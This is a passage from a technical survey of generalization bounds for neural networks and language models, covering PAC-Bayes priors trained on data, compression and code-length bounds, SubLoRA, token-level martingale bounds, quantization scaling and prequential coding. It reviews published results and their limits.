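Most of the divergence in these experiments came from the distance between a random starting point and a trained network. A prior closer to the trained network would reduce the divergence, and the theorem allows one as long as the prior does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) describes splitting the training set, using the first part to train the centre of the prior, and computing the bound on the rest. The posterior can still use all of the data. However, m now counts only the remaining examples, so if the prior uses 70% of the data, the divergence has to fall by more than 70% before the main part of the penalty shrinks.

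Training the prior on part of the data can make the bound much lower. Dziugaite and colleagues tested a network with 837,610 parameters on all ten MNIST digits. With a prior centred on the random initialization, the test error was 11.6% and the bound was 30.3%. With a prior trained on 70% of the data, the error was 2.2% and the bound was 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, a network with about 270,000 parameters had an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, whereas ordinary training reached about 16% error.

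They also proved that using data in the prior can be essential. In an example adapted from Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, the bound is vacuous even with the best possible fixed prior for the training algorithm, chosen with knowledge of the true data distribution. The training steps shrink over time, so the noise in the first few examples has a large effect on the final weights. This noise differs between training sets, so no fixed prior can be close to all the possible results. When the prior depends on the first 24 of the 100 training examples, the bound falls to about 15%.

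*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) reports even tighter results for a small convolutional network on MNIST. Replacing a random prior with one trained on half the data lowered the certificate from 21.7% to 1.55%, the test error from 5.1% to 1.04%, and the divergence from about 6,200 nats to a few.

They also trained three larger networks on CIFAR-10, using 70% of the data for the prior:

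| Layers | Parameters | Certificate | Test error | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 million | 25.0% | 21.4% | about 39 |
| 13 | 10 million | 18.3% | 15.7% | about 23 |
| 15 | 13 million | 18.1% | 14.6% | about 42 |

The certificate improved with size, mainly because the deeper networks made fewer errors. The gap between the certificate and the test error fell from about 3.6 points to 2.6 and then rose to 3.4. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note that the divergence generally fell with depth, and suggest that parameters move a shorter distance in higher-dimensional networks. With a prior trained on half the data, the divergence fell from about 220 nats to 105 and then rose to 130. Three architectures are too few to establish a trend, but the divergence did not grow in proportion to the parameter count.

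*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) avoids splitting the data by letting the prior depend on the whole training set, provided no single example can influence it much. The bound then needs a correction for using the same data twice. In practice, the resulting bounds were much looser. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report that the tightest MNIST certificate from this method was 21%, for a network with 12% error.

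### The held-out objection

If part of the data trains the prior, one could simply freeze the network at the center of the prior and test it on the remaining examples. In the MNIST experiment, this network already had a test error of 1.04%, the same as the final posterior. Testing it on the other 30,000 images would have given a margin of about 0.2 percentage points at 99% confidence.

On CIFAR-10, a held-out test would have certified a lower error than the PAC-Bayes bound did. When the nine-layer network's prior was trained on half the data, the network at the center of that prior had a test error of 25.2%. Testing it on the remaining 25,000 images would have certified an error of roughly 26%. The PAC-Bayes posterior was slightly more accurate, with an error of 24.5%, but its certified error was 30.3%.

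Dziugaite and colleagues accept much of this. They write that to get the tightest possible bound, one should use most of the extra data to train a better classifier and keep a small part for a test. But they point out that a PAC-Bayes posterior is learned from every example, and argue that the bound, unlike a held-out test, can help to explain generalization. A small divergence shows that the later examples moved the parameters only slightly, relative to the noise the network tolerates. A theory could try to explain this stability in training.

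The reply is convincing about the last part of training, but it does not explain why the prior's network generalizes so well. That network learned most of the task from the first part of the data, and the divergence includes none of that learning.

### A pretrained model as the prior

Developers now usually start with a model pretrained on a large general data set and adapt it to each task with a smaller set of examples. If the task examples played no part in pretraining, the pretrained model can serve as the centre of the prior, and all m task examples remain available for the bound. The penalty then covers only the adaptation and does not include the pretrained model's parameter count.

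The penalty can be small if the adaptation has a short description. If the prior gives a weight of at least 2^(−B) to any adaptation with a B-bit description, the main part of the penalty is √(B ln 2 / 2m). The effect of model size then depends on whether adaptations of larger pretrained models need longer or shorter descriptions.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers need to be trained to fine-tune a pretrained language model. They froze the model and trained only d new numbers, which a fixed random projection turned into changes to all of the model's parameters. They then looked for the smallest d that achieved 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. They did this for tasks including MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases and has about 3,700 training examples,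 and QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing and has about 363,000.

| Pretrained model | Numbers needed for MRPC | Numbers needed for QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

In each pair, the "Large" model has roughly three times as many parameters as the "Base" model but needs fewer numbers to adapt. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same general trend across a wider set of models. They also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model, measured it at regular intervals, and found that it needed fewer numbers to adapt to later tasks as pretraining went on. They interpret pretraining as learning a way to compress language tasks.

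If 16 bits are enough for each number, the penalty for QQP would be about 35 percentage points with BERT-Base and 14 with BERT-Large. For MRPC, which has far fewer examples, it would be about 56 points even with RoBERTa-Large, which is too much for a yes-or-no task because random guessing is wrong only half the time. These figures are illustrations rather than certificates, because rounding the numbers to 16 bits could reduce accuracy.

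The evidence on size is limited because Aghajanyan and colleagues compared existing models whose pretraining methods differed. They lacked the resources for the ideal experiment, which would train the same kind of model at many sizes with the same method. They consider the trend strong enough to outweigh the differences in pretraining, though the pretraining method mattered a great deal among models of similar size.

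### Bounds for prompts

A developer can also adapt a language model without changing its parameters, by searching for a prompt that makes it perform a task well. Each possible prompt then counts as a different network. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) uses a language model as the prior over prompts for image classifiers. If the language model assigns probability P to the chosen prompt, the divergence is ln(1/P), so ordinary-sounding prompts have small penalties. The bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error when labelled images were plentiful. The paper acknowledges that they do not explain why a short prompt can make the pretrained classifier perform well.

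*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* applies the method to small data sets. Its experiment used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech, with at most 160 labelled comments. To make relevant prompts more probable, the researchers first gave the model a short text stating that the prompt was for hate speech detection. An automated search for the prompt with the lowest bound then found "Is this hate speech?". The prior probability of this prompt was about one in 36 million (17.4 nats). Its test error was 11.2%, and the bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence.

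Without the introductory text, the best bound was 88.2%, or 73.4% after adjusting for the number of comments used. A search for accuracy alone produced a long, detailed prompt that had a complexity of 83 nats and a vacuous bound. This prompt had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1%, so the shorter prompt generalized better.

An error bound of 46.8% is only slightly better than a coin toss. If the team had instead fixed the prompt and tested it on 160 new comments, an 11.2% error rate would have given a bound of about 20% at the same confidence level. The experiment used only one model, so it does not show how the bound changes with model size. A larger model would improve the bound if it made fewer errors with an equally probable prompt, or if it assigned a higher probability to a good prompt.

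### Bounds for reinforcement learning

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes many answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits). With GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, a 208-bit description would give a penalty of about 10 percentage points. When the model learned from example solutions instead of rewards, it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

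Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used the same kind of small update to compute bounds for a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B. They had to deal with the randomness in the model's output, since a model can answer the same problem correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. A model normally chooses each token at random according to its probabilities. An equivalent method draws a random number for every possible token in advance, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers do not depend on the model, so one can treat them as part of the data, and the answer becomes a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model.

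Zhu and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" with a fairly large set of adjustable parameters. They then trained a "student", which had only 3,984 adjustable parameters, to match the teacher's token probabilities on text that the student wrote. Finally, they rounded each of the student's parameters to one of five values. The bound applies only to the rounded student, so the teacher's size and training do not affect the penalty. The complete description of each student took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits.

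They measured each student's accuracy on 4,096 training problems, with 64 answers to each. Their bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − √( ln(3/δ) / (2 × 4,096) ) − (1 + 1/√64) × √( (B ln 2 + 2 ln B + ln(3/δ)) / 2m ).

The first penalty accounts for measuring accuracy on a sample of the m training problems. The second accounts for the choice of student and the randomness of its answers. For mathematics, with B = 7,726 bits, m = 456,285 problems and δ = 0.05, the two penalties are about 2.2 and 8.6 points. For writing database queries, B is similar but m is about 2.5 million, so the second penalty falls to 3.7 points.

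Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below each student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The bounds therefore certify that each student learned something that carries over to new problems. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and the gap between the bound and the student's accuracy does not include this loss from compression.

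These bounds hold only if the base model is independent of the training problems. Some of the problem sets were public before Qwen3.5 came out, and if its developers trained it on those problems, the guarantee would not strictly apply. A held-out test would also give a tighter bound. With 4,096 new problems, its margin would be about 2 points, and setting them aside would use less than 1% of the mathematics data.

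The results do not show whether the bound improves with the size of the base model. All the main experiments used the 4-billion-parameter model. One comparison included a 2-billion-parameter model, and its bounds were lower than its accuracy before training. But that model used a different type of update with more trainable parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Zhu and colleagues say that nobody has shown that such small updates work on models hundreds of times larger without losing accuracy.

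According to the formula, if the update takes the same number of bits in a larger model, the penalty stays the same and the guarantee improves only as much as the student's accuracy does. The students used 16 numbers in each of 249 parts of the model, so applying the same design to a model with more layers would lengthen the description and loosen the bound. The bound would tighten only if larger models needed fewer bits in total, and Aghajanyan and colleagues' results suggest that they do for simpler language tasks.

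## Compression bounds for classifiers and language models

Zhu and colleagues could certify a language model's reasoning because their update to the model fitted into fewer than 8,000 bits. A compression bound extends this idea to an entire network. The bound is the training error plus a penalty that depends on the code length B, the number of bits in a description that a decoder can use to rebuild the network. A network with many parameters still has a small penalty if a short file can reproduce them all.

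### The code-length bound

Before seeing the training data, researchers fix a code that maps bit strings to networks. No string in the code may be the beginning of another, so a decoder can tell where each description ends. Fair coin tosses would produce a particular B-bit description with probability 2^(−B). These probabilities sum to at most 1, because a sequence of tosses can begin with only one complete description. They can therefore serve as the prior weights P(h).

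A network with a B-bit description then gets a share δ × 2^(−B) of the failure probability. For a loss between 0 and 1, putting this share in place of δ in Hoeffding's margin gives

t = √( (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the code has a generalization gap of at most its own t. This is a PAC-Bayes bound whose posterior is a single network. Ordinary computer files have no end marker, but adding one takes only about 2 ln B nats.

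ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. A penalty of at most 0.1 requires B ln 2 to be at most 2 × 1.28 million × 0.01 = 25,600, so B can be at most about 37,000 bits, or 4.6 kilobytes. A network with 25 million parameters stored at 4 bits each takes 100 million bits, so its penalty is about 5.2 and the bound is vacuous. The penalty is roughly √(0.35 B/m), where B/m is the number of bits per training example. It is 0.1 at about one bit for every 35 images and reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per image.

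This also explains why the bound cannot certify a network that has memorized random labels. Such a network reproduces every label from the CIFAR-10 images, so its description must contain at least as much information as the labels. With ten categories, that is about 3.3 bits per image on average, which makes the penalty exceed 1.

### Shorter descriptions of image classifiers

In 2018, Arora and colleagues measured how well a trained network's output withstands noise added inside the network. They showed that a network that withstands this noise well has a simpler counterpart that performs nearly as well, and they bounded the counterpart's error using the length of its description. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) lists this bound as vacuous on both MNIST and ImageNet.

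Zhou and colleagues used existing compression methods instead. They set most of a network's weights to zero and rounded the others to a short list of values, so the compressed file contained only the list, the positions of the remaining weights and the value of each. They then added random noise to those weights. This reduces the effective code length if many nearby settings work equally well, because there is no need to specify one exactly.

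For MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, the file took 452 kilobytes, and the noise lowered the effective length to 350 kilobytes. The pruned network misclassified 40% of validation images, and the bound was 96.5%. This was the first bound for ImageNet below 99.9%, the error rate of random guessing among 1,000 categories, and so the first nonvacuous one. The simple formula above would have given about 123%, but Zhou and colleagues used a form of the PAC-Bayes theorem that is tighter when the penalty is large. They still could not obtain a nonvacuous bound for AlexNet, which has 61 million parameters.

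*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* shortened the descriptions further by training only d numbers through a fixed random projection, as Aghajanyan and colleagues did, but starting from random weights instead of a pretrained model. A short program can regenerate the starting weights and the projection, so the file needs only the d numbers. The method also learns a small set of values during training, rounds each of the d numbers to one of them, and encodes the most common values with the fewest bits.

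| Method | Data set | Code length (kilobytes) | Training error | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning and rounding | MNIST | 6.2 | under 1% | 46% |
| Random projection | MNIST | 0.38 | about 4% | 11.6% |
| Pruning and rounding | ImageNet | 350 | 35% | 96.5% |
| Random projection | ImageNet | 46 | roughly 70–75% | 93.5% |

Zhou and colleagues report the 35% figure. The other training errors are estimates calculated from the code length and the bound. These estimates suggest that the ImageNet bound improved by only three points, although the description shrank by 87%, because the network with the shorter description made about twice as many training errors.

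On CIFAR-10, the random projection gave a bound of 58.2%. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet lowered it to 35.1%, because the file then had to describe only the changes. The bound also depended on structure in the data. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, had better bounds than fully connected networks of the same size, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pixels. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100%.

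Model size was the exception, since the bounds favoured smaller networks even though larger ones usually generalize better. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that a nonlinear compression method might produce bounds that favour larger networks.

### From images to documents

The bound needs independent examples, but the tokens in a text depend on those before them. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts each document as one example and defines its loss as the average number of bits per token that the model needs to predict it. Documents drawn independently from a source satisfy the assumption, no matter how strongly the tokens within each one depend on each other. The drawback is that m becomes much smaller. OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, has about 9 billion tokens but only around 8 million documents.

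A language model's loss also has no upper limit, because a model can assign almost no probability to the token that comes next. Lotfi and colleagues dealt with this through prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with uniform guesses:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V.

Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α) bits. The possible losses span a range of Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α), and the penalty in the code-length bound is multiplied by Δ. With V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, Δ is about 19 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss of any token. A larger α narrows the range but makes the predictions worse, so the researchers chose the value that gave the best bound.

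With 8 million documents and Δ = 19, keeping the penalty to one bit per token requires describing the entire language model in about 8 kilobytes. To get closer to that size, Lotfi and colleagues developed SubLoRA, which builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA writes the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, which have far fewer entries. SubLoRA uses a fixed random projection to generate those entries from an even smaller set of trained numbers. LoRA normally adapts a pretrained model, but Lotfi and colleagues used it to train one from random weights, so the description covered everything the model had learned.

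The results for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI design with 124 million parameters, were as follows:

| Training method | Bound (bits per token) | Validation loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The SubLoRA bound is nonvacuous and only about 1.6 bits above the validation loss. But the model it covers often writes ungrammatical text, and ordinary training produces a far better model.

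With SubLoRA, the bound hardly changed on a fixed data set while the parameter count rose about sevenfold, which is much better than a penalty that grows with the number of parameters. For models with 124, 354, 458, 773 and 849 million parameters, the bounds were 12.12, 11.96, 11.95, 12.10 and 12.01 bits. Lotfi and colleagues report that larger models compress better and have better bounds. All four larger models did have better bounds than the smallest, but by at most 0.17 bits, and the bounds did not improve steadily with size. The smallest model had the best bound on how often the correct token is missing from a model's top 100 guesses. The researchers tuned only that model thoroughly, so better settings might lower the bounds for the others.

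### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to count every token without assuming that tokens are independent. For a fixed model, the proof goes through the text in order and subtracts the actual loss on each token from the model's expected loss given the text before it. This difference may depend on the earlier text, but its average is zero whatever that text was. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, like the winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale can drift, and it gives the same formula as Hoeffding's inequality. The rest of the proof is unchanged, except that m is now the number of tokens.

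For OpenWebText, this raises m about a thousandfold and allows descriptions about a thousand times longer. SubLoRA's extreme compression is then unnecessary, so Lotfi and colleagues could take models that others had trained and round their weights to a few bits. The table shows their bounds for GPT-2 models on OpenWebText, and for Meta's LLaMA2 models, at 2 bits per weight, on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens.

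| Model | Parameters | Bound (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 4.52 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 6.14 | 14.97 |

All of these bounds are nonvacuous, including that of the largest model tested, which has 70 billion parameters. The rounded GPT-2 small also writes coherent text. But within each family, the bound gets worse as the model grows. At 2 bits per weight, LLaMA2-70B has about 0.12 bits of description per token of data, ten times as much as LLaMA2-7B, so its penalty is about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large. If Δ is around 17 bits, the penalty is about 3.4 bits for the 70B model and 1.1 bits for the 7B model. The larger model predicts text better, but not by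 enough to offset its larger penalty.

The bound also rose for models of antibody sequences, from 1.62 to 2.41 bits as the models grew from 94 to 377 million parameters. With a fixed number of bits per weight, even compute-optimal training would only keep the penalty constant as models grow. Shrinking it requires a bound that accounts for how much the loss varies, or a code that describes the training process instead of the finished weights.

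The token-level bound also covers less than the document-level one. It applies to the average loss on newly drawn next tokens for contexts already in the data set, but not to the loss on new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that predicting these tokens still requires generalization because many different tokens can follow most contexts. They estimated this average loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other language tasks. That is encouraging, but a correlation across a few related models does not extend the guarantee to new contexts.

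They also checked whether a Markov chain, a much simpler predictor, could achieve similar bounds. It predicts the next token from a table of how often each token followed the previous few. Its best bound was 10.5 bits, using one previous token, and longer contexts made the bound worse because the table grew quickly. GPT-2's bound improved with longer contexts, reaching 7.6 bits with 1,024 tokens.

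### Carrying the bound back to the original network

The main objection to compression bounds is that they apply to the compressed network, while people use the original. The compressed network can perform much worse. GPT-2 small trained with SubLoRA had a loss 6.2 bits per token higher than with ordinary training, so it typically gave the correct token about one seventieth of the probability that the ordinarily trained model did.

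*Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalization measures, argues that a bound made tight by accepting a large training error is "arguably measuring the quality of the compression scheme". It also found that the complexity term in the 2022 image-classifier bounds barely changed as the training set grew, although a good measure should reflect how the difficulty of learning changes with the amount of data. This is a reasonable criticism of the bounds as explanations of why the original network generalizes. It matters less when the bounds are used as certificates, because with a constant code length the penalty shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples.

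Bazinet and colleagues bound the original network's error by taking the error bound for a surrogate network and adding a bound on how often the two disagree. They tested this on an unmodified ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10. For the surrogate, they trained a similar network on half of the training data, then used SubLoRA to fit a small update on the other half. The surrogate had a test error of 15.0% and an error bound of 20.2%. Adding the disagreement bound gave an error bound of 35.1% for the original network. On MNIST, an easier task, the original network had a test error of 0.5% and an error bound of 3.5%.

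These certificates are much tighter than norm bounds, which exceeded 10²¹ percent for the same CIFAR-10 network. But their code lengths are misleadingly small. The CIFAR-10 update took only about 240 bits to encode, because the best bounds came from updates that barely improved the pretrained network, if at all. As with a PAC-Bayes prior trained on part of the data, the bound does not count what the network had already learned.

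A surrogate that is much less accurate than the original also limits how good the certificate can be. If the surrogate errs on a share s of inputs and the original on a smaller share t, they must disagree on at least s − t of them. The certificate for the original therefore cannot fall below 2s − t, which is about 24% in the CIFAR-10 example. With the same surrogate, a more accurate original raises this limit, so the surrogate must also improve for the certificate to improve with scale.

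The tightest certificates, 17.4% on CIFAR-10 and 1.8% on MNIST, came from surrogates that did not use compression. Bazinet and colleagues trained these surrogates on a random part of the data and tested them on the rest. For CIFAR-10, they measured disagreement between the surrogate and the original network on about 9,000 other images. If those images had labels, testing the original network on them directly would certify an error of about 6.5%. The method is therefore most useful when new inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive.

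Compression bounds can also limit how much the error rate rises when one model replaces another, even if both are too complex for a nonvacuous bound of their own. Bazinet and colleagues adapted two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to classify product reviews, then rounded them to 4 bits per weight. With a suitable rounding method for each model, they could guarantee that rounding added no more than about 2 percentage points to the error rate.

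### Counting features instead of weights

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, describe a model through its internal activity instead of its weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates the activity in one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their certificate applies to a restricted version of the model, in which the autoencoder's approximation replaces the layer's original activity and uses only features from a chosen pool.

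If the dictionary has K features and the pool has F, the logarithm of the number of possible pools is at most F ln(eK/F). This quantity, the Sparse Semantic Dimension, replaces B ln 2 in the code-length bound. The full bound on the original model's loss is the sum of the restricted model's loss, the average difference in loss that the autoencoder causes, a term for inputs that need features outside the pool, and the complexity penalty.

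The theorem requires the language model and the autoencoder to be final before the evaluation sample is drawn. The evaluation sequences must be independent, and the pool must contain all the features needed for most inputs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens each and smoothed the predictions with α = 0.5. The table gives the main parts of the bound in bits per token for GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters.

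| Model | Restricted model's loss | Autoencoder's effect | Missing features | Complexity penalty | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.35 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 6.96 | 14.86 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.39 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 6.49 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

Both bounds are nonvacuous, and the original models remain unchanged. But the pools contained 99% of GPT-2's dictionary and 98% of Gemma's. The formula also greatly overstates the number of such pools. There are as many ways to choose the few features to leave out as to choose those to keep, and counting the former reduces the complexity penalties to about 1.5 and 2.2 bits.

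Even this penalty is avoidable, because the pools were chosen using separate calibration text. The evaluation sample played no part in the choice, so an ordinary held-out bound applies. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the original model gives a tighter result. For Gemma, the Hoeffding margin would be about 0.09 bits. They defend their bound as a way to connect generalization to the model's internal structure, and suggest that an unusually large number of active features could indicate that an input is unlike the training data.

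They also argue that larger models have more compressible internal features. When they used only 1,000 calibration sequences to choose the pool, 33% of GPT-2's inputs needed a feature outside it, compared with 10% of Gemma's. GPT-2's bound became vacuous, but Gemma's did not. However, the models differ in much more than size, including their training data, vocabulary and autoencoders. Gemma's autoencoder has a dictionary one third smaller, which by itself lowers the complexity penalty. A fair test of the effect of size would need models from one family, with autoencoders trained in the same way.

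## Language-model bounds that tighten with scale

The token-level bounds of Lotfi and colleagues got worse as models grew within each family, and even compute-optimal training would only have kept their penalty constant. Finzi and colleagues improved the formula in 2025, and Qiu and colleagues found a much shorter description of the model in 2026.

### A smaller penalty for the same description

Let C be the length of a model's description in nats, divided by the number of training tokens D. For a model with N parameters rounded to b bits each,

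C ≈ (N/D) × b ln 2.

Under compute-optimal training, N/D is about 1/20, so at 4 bits per parameter C is about 0.14 for a model of any size.

The earlier penalty was Δ√(C/2), where Δ is the range of possible losses. Because C is well below 1, √C is much larger than C. The square root comes from Azuma's inequality, which, like Hoeffding's, allows for every loss to vary across the whole range.

Freedman's inequality, a 1975 result about martingales, gives a penalty closer to C when the losses vary little. But it requires the true variance of the losses, which nobody knows for natural text. Finzi and colleagues proved a version that needs only the training data. For each token, they compare the model's actual loss with the average loss it would have if the next token were drawn from its own predicted probabilities. The loss variation, Σ, summarizes these differences. Σ is at most about twice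 their root mean square, and the exact formula gives values roughly five times smaller than this bound.

The full bound applies to a simplified model, which is the original after rounding and prediction smoothing:

loss of simplified model ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding gap.

The rounding gap is the increase in training loss that rounding causes. The terms C ln V and √(2C) both come from smoothing, which mixes a share α of uniform guesses into the predictions. This limits the loss to at most ln(V/α), and the new inequality multiplies that limit by C, giving C ln V + C ln(1/α). More smoothing reduces C ln(1/α) but increases the loss by roughly α nats per token when α is small. The sum of C ln(1/α) and this increase is smallest at α ≈ C/(1 + C), where it is at most √(2C). At 4 bits per parameter, α is about 12%.

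### The test on Pythia models

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published the training data and many checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. This let the researchers pick the point at which each model had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. The two smallest models reached this point so early in training that few checkpoints were available, so the researchers interpolated. They rounded the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ and set δ to 0.01.

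The bound fell as the models grew, much as the training loss did. The loss variation followed the fitted curve

Σ ≈ 0.27 + 8337 N^(−0.54),

which gives about 0.75 for 70 million parameters and 0.31 for 6.9 billion. The floor of 0.27 presumably reflects the unpredictability of text itself. The rounding gap also shrank with size.

However, these are the small terms. At 4 bits, the fall in Σ lowers the penalty by only about 0.16 nats over that hundredfold range of sizes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C ln V and √(2C) add up to about 2 nats, and they do not change with model size if b is fixed. The training loss is also around 2 nats, so the bound is well below the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing. But the certified gap levels off above 2 nats however large the model becomes.

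### Whether larger models are easier to round

The penalty would keep falling if larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. Rounding raises the loss most when it moves the weights in directions where the loss curves sharply. For an idealized rounding method, the number of bits per parameter needed for a given rounding gap depends mainly on log₂(T/√N), where T is the sum of the square roots of the curvatures in all directions. If T grows more slowly than √N, larger models need fewer bits per parameter.

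Their evidence for this is weak. They plotted the curvatures of a 70-million-parameter model, found that most were close to zero, and concluded that T grows more slowly than N. The argument holds only if T grows more slowly than √N, which is a stricter condition, and measurements at one size cannot establish a growth rate. The idealized method also requires too much computation to run.

Direct measurements disagree on how rounding error changes with model size. Finzi and colleagues found that it falls as models grow. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) also applied GPTQ to Pythia checkpoints, but fitted a rounding gap proportional to D^0.525/N^0.226. When D is 20N, this gap grows as N^0.30, so a model ten times larger would have twice the gap. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found exponents of 0.507 for data and 0.344 for parameters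 in smaller models. They treat the gap as roughly a function of D/N, which would make it constant under compute-optimal training, though their fitted exponents imply slow growth.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain part of the disagreement. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) tracked rounding error through training runs of up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, the error stayed fairly constant for trillions of tokens, then jumped when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end. The researchers also trained their own small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, and the errors after this final stage were similar regardless of the amount of data. They argue that the two 2024 studies mistook an effect of the learning rate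 for an effect of data.

This is also consistent with a problem in the Pythia test, where Finzi and colleagues left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it did not round properly. They suggest that the drop in learning rate was the cause, since only this checkpoint came from the end of a training run, while the others came from the middle of longer runs. A developer training a compute-optimal model would normally lower the learning rate before stopping, so the rounding gap of a finished model could be larger than the measured one.

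Rounding during training may help, since the network can adapt to it. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that, with this approach, the error at 4 bits falls with model size but rises with the number of training tokens. Any method that stores each parameter separately in a whole number of bits still needs at least one bit per parameter, however little the model has learned.

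### Estimating information from the loss curve

A newly initialized network with a billion parameters has a very short description because its architecture and a random seed are enough to specify it. Everything else in the trained network comes from the training data. Prequential coding, an idea from the 1980s, uses this to describe a network through its training instead of its final weights.

A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of the untrained network. The sender uses the network's predictions to compress the first piece of training data, which takes as many nats as the network's loss on that piece. Both then train their copies on it and move on to the next piece. At the end, the receiver has the whole data set and the trained network, and the total length of the message is the area under the loss curve.

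This description of the network is valid but too long to be useful. At an average loss of 3 nats per token, C would be 3 and C ln V would be about 32 nats, three times the loss from uniform guessing. Most of the message describes unpredictable details of the text that the network never learned.

To estimate the information in the network alone, Finzi and colleagues subtract the number of nats that the final network would need to compress the same data. What remains is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The usual formula for loss predicts how this area grows. After k tokens, the loss is above its final value by about v(k^(−β) − D^(−β)), and adding this up over all D tokens gives approximately

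(β/(1 − β)) × v D^(1−β).

With β = 0.37, the information grows as D^0.63, so the information per token falls as training continues.

From the measured loss curves of the Pythia models, a model with N parameters is estimated to contain about 6 × 10⁵ × N^0.5 bits of information, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would contain about three times as much information, and C would fall by a factor of about three. The estimate equals 4 bits per parameter at N ≈ 22 billion. For smaller models, including all of those tested, it exceeds the size of the weights rounded to 4 bits each and so gives a worse bound, but one that improves steadily with size.

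This estimate does not provide a certificate. The prequential message may be longer than the shortest description of the data and the network together, and the description subtracted from it may be longer than the shortest description of the data given the network. Subtracting too much makes the result too small, so the difference is not an upper bound on the information in the network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains this problem and adds that there is no guarantee of a decoder that could rebuild the network in a reasonable time. A generalization bound requires only a valid code, so the decoder's speed does not matter for that purpose.

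### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues replaced the estimate with an explicit code. Their method, requential coding, describes a student network that learns from a teacher network. The teacher usually has the same architecture and trains on real data. The student trains on text that it generates itself, with the teacher determining which pieces it uses:

1. An encoder and a decoder start with identical copies of the untrained student and the same random seed.
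2. The student generates a numbered sequence of candidate batches. Both sides can produce exactly the same sequence, because they have the same student and the same seed.
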